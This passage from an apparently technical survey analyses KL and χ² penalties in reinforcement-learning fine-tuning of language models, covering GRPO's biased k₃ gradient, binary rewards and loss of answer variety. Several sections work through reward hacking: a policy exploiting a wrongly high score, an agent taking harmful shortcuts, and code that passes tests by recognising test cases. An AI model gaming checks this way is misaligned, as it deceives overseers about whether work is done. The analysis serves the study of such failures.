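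The exact optimum does even worse than the example suggests. At β = 10, it gives the useless answer practically every time, because the factor exp(1,000/10) far outweighs the answer's one-in-a-million probability under the reference model. To keep that answer below 1%, β would have to be at least 108. At that β, an ordinary difference of 1 in reward would change the odds between two answers by less than 1%, so the model would learn almost nothing from its good rewards.

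Kwa and colleagues also prove a result that supports the penalty. When the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, relaxing the penalty increases the true reward without causing a collapse. They measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so their warning applies mainly to other sources of reward that developers may use later. A designer can also cap the scores. With a cap of 10 in the example, moving 1% of the probability gains only 0.1. However, the reward can then no longer distinguish between good answers that would score above the cap.

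### A reference policy that imitates people

The reference model can cause trouble even when reward errors have light tails. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference model that has learned to predict what a trusted person would do. A policy that stays close to this predictor can still act unlike the person, because in an unfamiliar situation a good predictor is uncertain and gives some probability to things the person would never do.

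For example, a predictor might assign 99.9% probability to the person being careful and never taking a harmful shortcut, and 0.1% to them always taking it. If the agent takes the shortcut at its first opportunity, the log ratio is log 1,000, or 6.9. That rules out the careful person, so the predictor assigns probability 1 to every later shortcut, and these add nothing to the penalty.

Over 1,000 steps, the total divergence is still 6.9, or 0.007 per step. If the reference had been the careful person, the divergence would have been infinite. If each shortcut raises the proxy reward by 0.1, the agent gains 100 in total, and the penalty exceeds that gain only if β is above about 14. A run ten times as long would need a β ten times as large.

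Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised Bayesian predictor, using algorithmic information theory, which measures how simple a behaviour is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They say the systems of the time were too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes, but they fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the result could matter in practice.

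The penalty can still be useful despite this argument. A large enough β discourages the shortcut in any run of limited length, and the predictor may be nearly certain about situations that come up in ordinary use. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives an action substantial probability only if every plausible model of the trusted person does. In the example, this reference would give the shortcut no probability, because the careful person never takes it.

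### Chi-squared penalties on answers

For the answer with a mistaken score of 1,000, the KL divergence was only 0.08 but the χ² divergence was 100. The bound that Laidlaw and colleagues used in control tasks also applies here, so a policy can raise the average error by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the errors under π_ref. The standard deviation is √(0.000001 × 1,000²) = 1 and √χ² is 10, so the bound is 10, which matches the policy's gain. Training the reward model on comparisons from the reference policy can keep the typical error under that policy small, so the designer has some control over both factors.

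The bound holds only if the errors have a finite standard deviation, and the pattern in the table is on the borderline. If enormous errors were any more common, a policy could make the same gain with an arbitrarily small χ² divergence.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a χ² penalty into DPO. They penalise β(KL + χ²/2), and for each answer the optimum satisfies

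r(x, y) = β(log ρ + ρ) + a constant for the prompt, where ρ = π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

The only change from DPO is to replace log ρ with log ρ + ρ in the formula for the labellers' choices. For large rewards, ρ now grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. At β = 10, the useless answer with a score of 1,000 gets a probability of about one in 10,000, compared with nearly 1 under the KL penalty alone.

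Huang and colleagues prove that the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Its shortfall against a policy π is of order √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data and C is the average of π/π_ref under π. C equals 1 plus the χ² divergence of π from π_ref. The result matters because DPO's data may cover a good policy but miss another that fits the comparisons equally well, as in the example with the bare "Yes". The bound can be very loose, because it also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. It also assumes that the learner can represent the regularised optimum.

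A χ² penalty also limits real improvements. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, training raises the probability of an answer with a reason from 0.1 to 0.20 under the combined penalty, and to 0.45 under KL alone. A smaller β would allow a larger increase, but it would still be hard to make an excellent answer likely if the reference model almost never writes it.

KL is also easier to compute because, unlike χ², it adds up token by token. If the new policy makes every token in a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely, and a few such answers can dominate an estimate of χ² from samples.

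## Training reasoning models with and without a KL penalty

Developers train language models to reason by giving them problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. One of the main reasons for a KL penalty is to keep the policy from exploiting a learned reward model. That reason is weaker here because there is no such model, and some developers have dropped the penalty. Others keep a KL term in their code, but its gradient is often different from the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref).

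### Where GRPO puts the penalty

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the program samples a group of answers and scores them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The group average replaces the critic that PPO has to train.

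GRPO also moves the KL term. As Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, describe, PPO calculates advantages from a reward that already includes the KL penalty, whereas GRPO adds the penalty to the objective at the end. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, write out the estimate that GRPO uses at each token:

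k₃ = π_ref(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1 + log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

where a is the sampled token. The ratio π_ref/π averages to 1 under π, so k₃ has the same average as the log ratio, which is the KL divergence. It is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. As a way to measure the divergence, it is a good choice. The difficulty comes when a program differentiates it.

### The gradient at one state

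Let ∇ be the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. By the product rule,

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ ∇π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + Σ π(a) ∇log π(a)

Because π(a)∇log π(a) = ∇π(a), the second sum is the derivative of the total probability. That total is always 1, so the sum is zero. Using the same identity in the first sum gives

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) ∇log π(a)]

The gradient of the KL divergence is the ordinary policy gradient for a reward equal to the log ratio. Subtracting β times the log ratio from the reward, and holding that term constant during the update, therefore gives the correct gradient.

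Using an estimate of the divergence as a loss is different. If f is any quantity that depends on both the action and the policy, then

∇E_π[f(a)] = E_π[f(a) ∇log π(a) + ∇f(a)]

Changing the policy changes both how often it samples each action, which gives the first term, and the penalty computed for that action, which gives the second. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled actions as fixed, so it returns only the second term.

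*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out how this affects three common estimates and identifies the problem in open-source training projects and in GRPO's published pseudocode.

We can check these results on the choice between A and B. The reference takes A with probability 0.1, the current policy takes each action with probability 0.5, and its parameter is the log odds of A. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The true divergence is 0.511, and its derivative is (1.609 × 0.5 + 0.588 × 0.5)/2 = 0.549.

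| Estimate | If A | If B | Average | Average derivative as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | 1.609 | −0.588 | 0.511 | 0 |
| Half the squared log ratio | 1.295 | 0.173 | 0.734 | 0.549 |
| GRPO's k₃ | 0.809 | 0.212 | 0.511 | 0.400 |

Of the three estimators of the KL divergence, only half the squared log ratio has the right derivative, but it overestimates the divergence. The log ratio and k₃ both estimate the divergence correctly on average.

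The log ratio fails as a loss because π_ref enters it only as an additive constant, which disappears on differentiation. The remaining term, ∇log π(a), averages to zero, so the loss adds noise to the update without holding the policy near the reference. The derivative of half the squared log ratio is the log ratio times ∇log π(a), which averages to ∇KL(π‖π_ref). For k₃, the derivative averages to −Σ π_ref(a)∇log π(a), the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref‖π).

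Tang and Munos call the restraint from k₃ incidental. Multiplying the term π_ref/π − 1 by any constant c leaves the average estimate unchanged but multiplies the average gradient by c. At c = 0, the estimate is the plain log ratio, which doesn't restrain the policy because its average gradient is zero.

### What the opposite divergence does

The two divergences are almost the same when the policy is close to the reference. If the policy takes A with probability 0.12, the derivatives are 0.0216 for KL(π‖π_ref) and 0.0200 for KL(π_ref‖π). Further from the reference, the divergences behave quite differently.

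Suppose first that the policy takes A with probability 0.99 and almost never takes B. The derivative is 0.067 for KL(π‖π_ref) and 0.89 for KL(π_ref‖π), so GRPO's loss pulls the policy back toward π_ref about 13 times as strongly. But nearly all of this pull comes from samples of B. A small group of samples will usually contain none, and the loss then has little effect.

Now suppose the reference chooses A only once in a million times and the policy chooses it half the time. The derivatives are 3.45 for KL(π‖π_ref) and 0.5 for KL(π_ref‖π). As the reference probability of A approaches zero, the first grows without limit, but the second never exceeds 1. GRPO's loss therefore discourages the policy from losing answers that the reference gives, but does less than KL(π‖π_ref) would to discourage answers that the reference almost never gives.

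The best policy changes too. For a single choice with a penalty of β KL(π_ref‖π), it is

π*(a) = β π_ref(a)/(λ − r(a))

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, the original reference and β = 0.5, this policy takes A with probability 0.585. Under KL(π‖π_ref) the probability was 0.451. At β = 0.1, B keeps a probability of 8.9%, compared with 0.04%. A coefficient that a developer tuned for one implementation can therefore have a very different effect in another.

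The names add to the confusion. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref‖π) the reverse KL, while Zhang and colleagues use that name for KL(π‖π_ref).

### Penalties on later tokens

An early token in an answer affects which states the model reaches later. The correct gradient of the KL penalty over a whole answer therefore multiplies ∇log π(y_t|s_t) by the sum of the log ratios from token t to the end. A loss that treats each token separately keeps only the log ratio at token t, so it omits the token's effect on later log ratios.

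In the earlier example, the reference gives "Yes" probability 0.5, and the new policy gives it probability 0.8. After "Yes", the policy's expected further divergence from the reference is 0.223. The local derivative with respect to the log odds of "Yes" is 0.16 × log 4 = 0.222, and the full derivative is 0.16 × (log 4 + 0.223) = 0.257. If "Yes" instead led to a long explanation with a total divergence of 5, the full derivative would be 1.02, but the local one would still be 0.222. The local loss would then discourage "Yes" much less than the full loss, because it ignores the divergence that follows. A3C's local entropy bonus likewise ignores how an action affects later entropy.

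With k₃, the program averages KL(π_ref‖π) at each token over text from the current policy, whereas the same divergence between whole answers averages over text from the reference policy. Tang and Munos conclude that the resulting update isn't even part of the gradient of a divergence between whole answers.

The correct gradient isn't much harder to compute. For each token, the program can sum the log ratios from that token to the end of the answer and treat the sum as a constant when differentiating, as it would with a return. Tang and Munos also reduce the noise by subtracting the average total log ratio of the other answers in the batch.

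### Answers from an older policy

GRPO often makes several updates with one batch of answers, so after the first update the samples come from an older policy, π_old. Estimating an average under the current policy π from these samples requires weighting each one by the importance weight w = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s). GRPO's reward term includes such a weight, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its KL term doesn't.

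The weight matters even at the first update, when π and π_old are the same and w = 1. The derivative of w is then ∇log π(a), so differentiating w × k₃ gives k₃∇log π(a) + ∇k₃. The first term is the one that automatic differentiation leaves out when k₃ is not weighted. In the example, it adds 0.149 to the derivative of 0.400, giving the correct 0.549. At a single state, the missing weight therefore explains both the error that Tang and Munos found and the error from old samples.

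Importance weights also cause problems in long runs. When an agent uses tools, one run can take minutes, so some machines keep generating runs with old copies of the model while another trains. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang notes that the generating and training copies can assign different probabilities even when their parameters are identical, because the software for generating text uses different numerical routines from the software for training. In the earlier 200-token example, the weight would be about 17,000, but its logarithm is only 9.8. Programs usually clip such weights, which biases the update.

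Zhang's least-squares method uses the logarithm instead, with the sampling policy as the reference. The method uses a constant for each state, β log Z, which normally requires a sum over all possible actions. Zhang replaces this constant with the average reward under the sampling policy plus β KL(π_sampler‖π), which equals β log Z when π is optimal. With our usual reference as the sampling policy and β = 0.5, the average reward is 0.1 and the KL term is 0.147, which add up to the 0.247 we found for the single choice.

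In the token-by-token version, the program uses advantages, which average to zero, so only the KL part remains. The program can estimate it by drawing one or more extra tokens from the sampling policy at each position, without continuing the text from them. These draws must be independent of the token in the answer, because reusing that token would cancel the update. The method needs only one answer per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group. So far, only proofs support the method, and Zhang lists large-scale tests as a next step.

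### Tests of the different losses

Tang and Munos first tested the estimates on choices among 100 actions, where they could compute the exact gradient. Starting from a policy far from the reference, they tried to minimise KL(π‖π_ref) alone. Differentiating the log ratio made the divergence increase, probably because the policy drifted at random. The k₃ loss reduced it, but more slowly than the correct estimates did. When they added rewards, the k₃ loss took the policy to the optimum for a KL(π_ref‖π) penalty instead of the intended KL(π‖π_ref) penalty.

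Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics problems. Differentiating the log ratio gave the least reward for a given divergence, as we would expect from a penalty with no average effect. The k₃ loss and the correct token-level estimate gave similar results. Tang and Munos suggest that this is because the policy stayed near the reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal.

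The difference was clear in a distillation task, where the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. There was no reward, and the only objective was to minimise the divergence between the models, which was large at the start. The k₃ loss barely reduced it. The correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and the gradient for whole answers reduced it faster still, especially with less noisy estimates. This shows that the errors matter when the divergence is large. Tang and Munos leave to further work how much they matter in long reasoning training.

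Zhang and colleagues compared complete training methods. Their regularised policy gradient (RPG) includes the importance weights and can use either direction of KL. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 13,900 mathematics problems with answers of up to 8,000 tokens. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on three competition benchmarks after 400 training steps, with 32 samples per problem.

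| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5 | 33.5 | 91.1 |
| DAPO | 54.4 | 44.7 | 93.8 |
| RPG with KL(π_old‖π) | 59.1 | 48.3 | 94.5 |
| RPG with KL(π‖π_old) | 57.1 | 50.7 | 94.0 |

DAPO is a 2025 variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The RPG rows show its REINFORCE-style versions, which hold the weights and log ratios constant during differentiation. Neither direction of KL did better on every benchmark.

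The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the corrected KL term, because RPG also used DAPO's wider limits on each update, its filter for prompts that were too easy or too hard, and its penalty for overlong answers. The comparison with DAPO is closer, but RPG also changed how importance weights are clipped. Each AIME benchmark has only 30 problems, so a difference of 6 percentage points is about two problems.

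RPG also replaces its reference policy with the current policy, either at regular intervals or when the average divergence passes a limit. The results are therefore evidence for limiting how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, not for keeping it close to the original model.

### Rewards that are only correct or incorrect

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly has the same expected reward, whether it repeats one solution or uses every valid method.

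Let p₀ be the proportion of the reference model's answers to a prompt that are correct. If we treat all correct answers as action A and all incorrect ones as action B, the earlier formula gives the optimum under β KL(π‖π_ref):

P(correct) = p₀ exp(1/β)/(1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(1/β))

The correct answers keep their relative probabilities, so as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on the answer being correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calls this the filtered model, since we could sample from it by drawing answers from the reference model and throwing away the incorrect ones.

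The KL penalty selects the filtered model because, for any policy q that is always correct,

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖filtered model) + log(1/p₀)

The second term is the same for every such policy, and the first is zero only for the filtered model. In our earlier example, the two correct answers, A1 and A2, had reference probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02. The filtered model's divergence is log 10 = 2.303, compared with 2.526 for always answering A1.

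In a single-choice problem, the penalty in GRPO's loss would also lead to the filtered model, because its optimum also depends only on the reference probability and the reward. It would approach that limit more slowly, as we saw when B still had 8.9% of the probability at β = 0.1.

The formula can also help in choosing β. To make a proportion μ of answers correct, we need

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p₀)/p₀)

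For μ = 0.9, β is 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time and 0.46 if it is correct half the time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends choosing μ, which has a clear meaning for any reference model, and calculating β from it.

Training usually applies one β to prompts of very different difficulty. At β = 0.23, the reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 77. This raises accuracy from 10% to 90% on one prompt and from 50% to 99% on another, but a prompt that starts at 0.1% reaches only about 7%.

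*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* overstates the match when it describes GRPO as optimising precisely this regularised objective, even apart from the gradient of k₃. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the gap between the scaled rewards for correct and incorrect answers is about 2 when half the answers are correct, but about 10 when 1% are. With a fixed β, the penalty is therefore weaker relative to the reward on hard prompts.

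### Why the filtered model can be out of reach

The filtered model gives incorrect answers zero probability, but a language model always gives them some. KL(π‖filtered model) is therefore infinite for every ordinary policy and can't serve as a training loss. The opposite divergence, KL(filtered model‖π), is finite, and minimising it trains the policy to imitate correct answers drawn from the reference.

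This difference matters when the learner can't represent the filtered model exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with answers of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. An answer is correct if the first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible answers are correct. The reference model's answers are correct 35% of the time. The learner chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first.

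The learner can still be correct by repeating a single token. Exact optimisation put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and on 000 alone at β = 0.1. Entropy eventually fell from about 3.1 to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model.

Imitating the filtered model instead kept much more variety, but the best imitation was correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference. In this example, there is a trade-off between accuracy and variety, and the choice of divergence determines which one is reduced. Real language models can condition on the whole text, so the conflict may be milder for them.

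Removing the restriction on the learner didn't prevent collapse when β was small. Gradient ascent from the reference still moved to a policy with almost no variety, even though the learner could represent the filtered model. Starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the problem, so lowering β gradually may work better than using a small value from the start.

### How training without a penalty loses variety

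Without a penalty, all policies that always answer correctly earn the same reward, so the result of training depends on the path it takes. This path can favour answers that were already common.

Suppose a policy has a separate parameter, or logit, for each answer, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the expected reward J with respect to an answer's logit is

π(y)(r(y) − J)

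At the start, A1, A2 and the incorrect answer B have probabilities of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.9, so J is 0.1. The gradient of J with respect to the logit is 0.072 for A1 and 0.018 for A2. Both answers are correct, but A1's logit rises four times as fast as A2's, which makes A1 even more common relative to A2.

If we follow the exact gradient in very small steps, A1 is 27 times as likely as A2 by the time the policy is 90% correct, and 88 times as likely when it is 99% correct. A2's probability is then about 1%, lower than at the start, even though A2 is also correct. This happens without any sampling error or flaw in the reward. A positive KL penalty pushes the ratio back toward its original value of 4 to 1.

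Training without a fixed penalty doesn't necessarily reduce the variety of answers. The mirror-descent updates described earlier preserve the proportions among correct answers because they multiply the probability of each by the same factor. Ordinary gradient steps don't preserve these proportions, and a neural network shares parameters between answers, which makes it harder to predict how their probabilities will change during training.

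Researchers often measure whether variety has fallen using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites several papers in which training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below that of the original model.

Suppose the original model solves each problem in a set with probability 0.1 on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, is 99.9%. If training makes it always solve half the problems and never solve the others, both figures become 50%.

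Ties between correct answers don't fully explain a fall in pass@k, because a model that always gives the same correct answer to a problem has a perfect pass@k on it. Pass@k falls only if the model becomes more reliably wrong on some problems. This could happen if it learns to prefer one method everywhere, including on problems where only a rarer method works.

Low entropy isn't always harmful. When Zhang and colleagues widened the limits on each update in one version of RPG, the policy's entropy fell substantially, while training rewards and answer lengths stayed similar. They suggest that the lower entropy caused the gain in performance. Entropy measures how concentrated the policy is, regardless of whether its answers are right, so we can't tell from entropy alone whether training has removed useful methods or only mistakes.

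*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* also cites work on other divergences. Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) found that objectives closer to KL(filtered model‖π) gave more variety but less precision. Li and colleagues (2025) reported that replacing KL(π‖π_ref) with KL(π_ref‖π) or a symmetric divergence improved both pass@1 and pass@k. If so, changing the divergence is an alternative to keeping or dropping the usual penalty.

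### Dropping the penalty or resetting the reference

The main argument for dropping the KL penalty, as DAPO does, is that it keeps the model too close to the original, when learning to reason through a problem for thousands of tokens may require writing very differently. Dropping the penalty also saves memory, because training no longer requires the reference model.

DAPO, which has no KL penalty, outperformed GRPO in tests by Zhang and colleagues, so good results don't require the penalty. The tests don't isolate the effect of removing it, because DAPO changes other parts of GRPO too. DAPO still limits the size of each update.

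ProRL, another method from 2025, keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference to a recent version of the policy, so that the model can keep changing during long training runs. With exact updates, resetting the reference is equivalent to lowering β, as we saw with moving references, so repeated resets move the policy towards the filtered model of the original reference.

Real updates contain errors, and resets make those errors part of the reference. If training accidentally makes A2 a hundred times rarer than A1, a penalty towards the original model pulls the policy back towards the original ratio of 4 to 1. After a reset, the penalty pulls the policy towards the new ratio of 100 to 1.

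A reset also weakens the protection against a flawed checker. Suppose that, on a hard problem, the reference never finds a real solution but once in a million attempts writes code that passes the tests by recognising the test cases. At β = 0.1, the optimum writes such code 2% of the time. After one reset, the next optimum writes it 99.8% of the time. The danger is smaller when the reference often finds real solutions, because the reward increases their probability by the same factor.

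### Can training find answers the reference lacks?

A further argument concerns whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yuan and Xie describe the question as still debated, but cite growing evidence for the second view. They also report a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues (2025). To come close to the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, an algorithm may need a number of samples of at least the order of

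min(C, exp(R_max/β))

where R_max is the highest possible reward and C is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the optimum and under the reference.

Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy solves it 99.8% of the time, so C is about a million. The bound implies that training may need about a million samples, which is roughly how many it takes to see one correct answer. A larger β lowers the bound, but it also reduces how much the optimal policy improves on the reference. At β = 0.23, the optimal policy solves the problem less than once in 10,000 attempts.

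This isn't an argument for removing the KL penalty, because a model trained without one still gets no direction for improvement from a reward that is always 0. It still has to find its first correct answer.

Yuan and Xie instead attribute the apparent limit to how language models represent the state, as a record of everything written so far. They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. One received its full history of moves, and the other received only the current state of the puzzle. Using only the current state raised accuracy from 92.3% to 97.1% on Sudoku, from 2.5% to 76.1% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 0.2% to 75.0% on Futoshiki, a number puzzle. These puzzles have a compact state that a program can track, but such a state is harder to define for an open-ended proof or essay. Still, the results suggest that at least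 part of the apparent limit comes from the state representation, which neither dropping the penalty nor resetting its reference would change.
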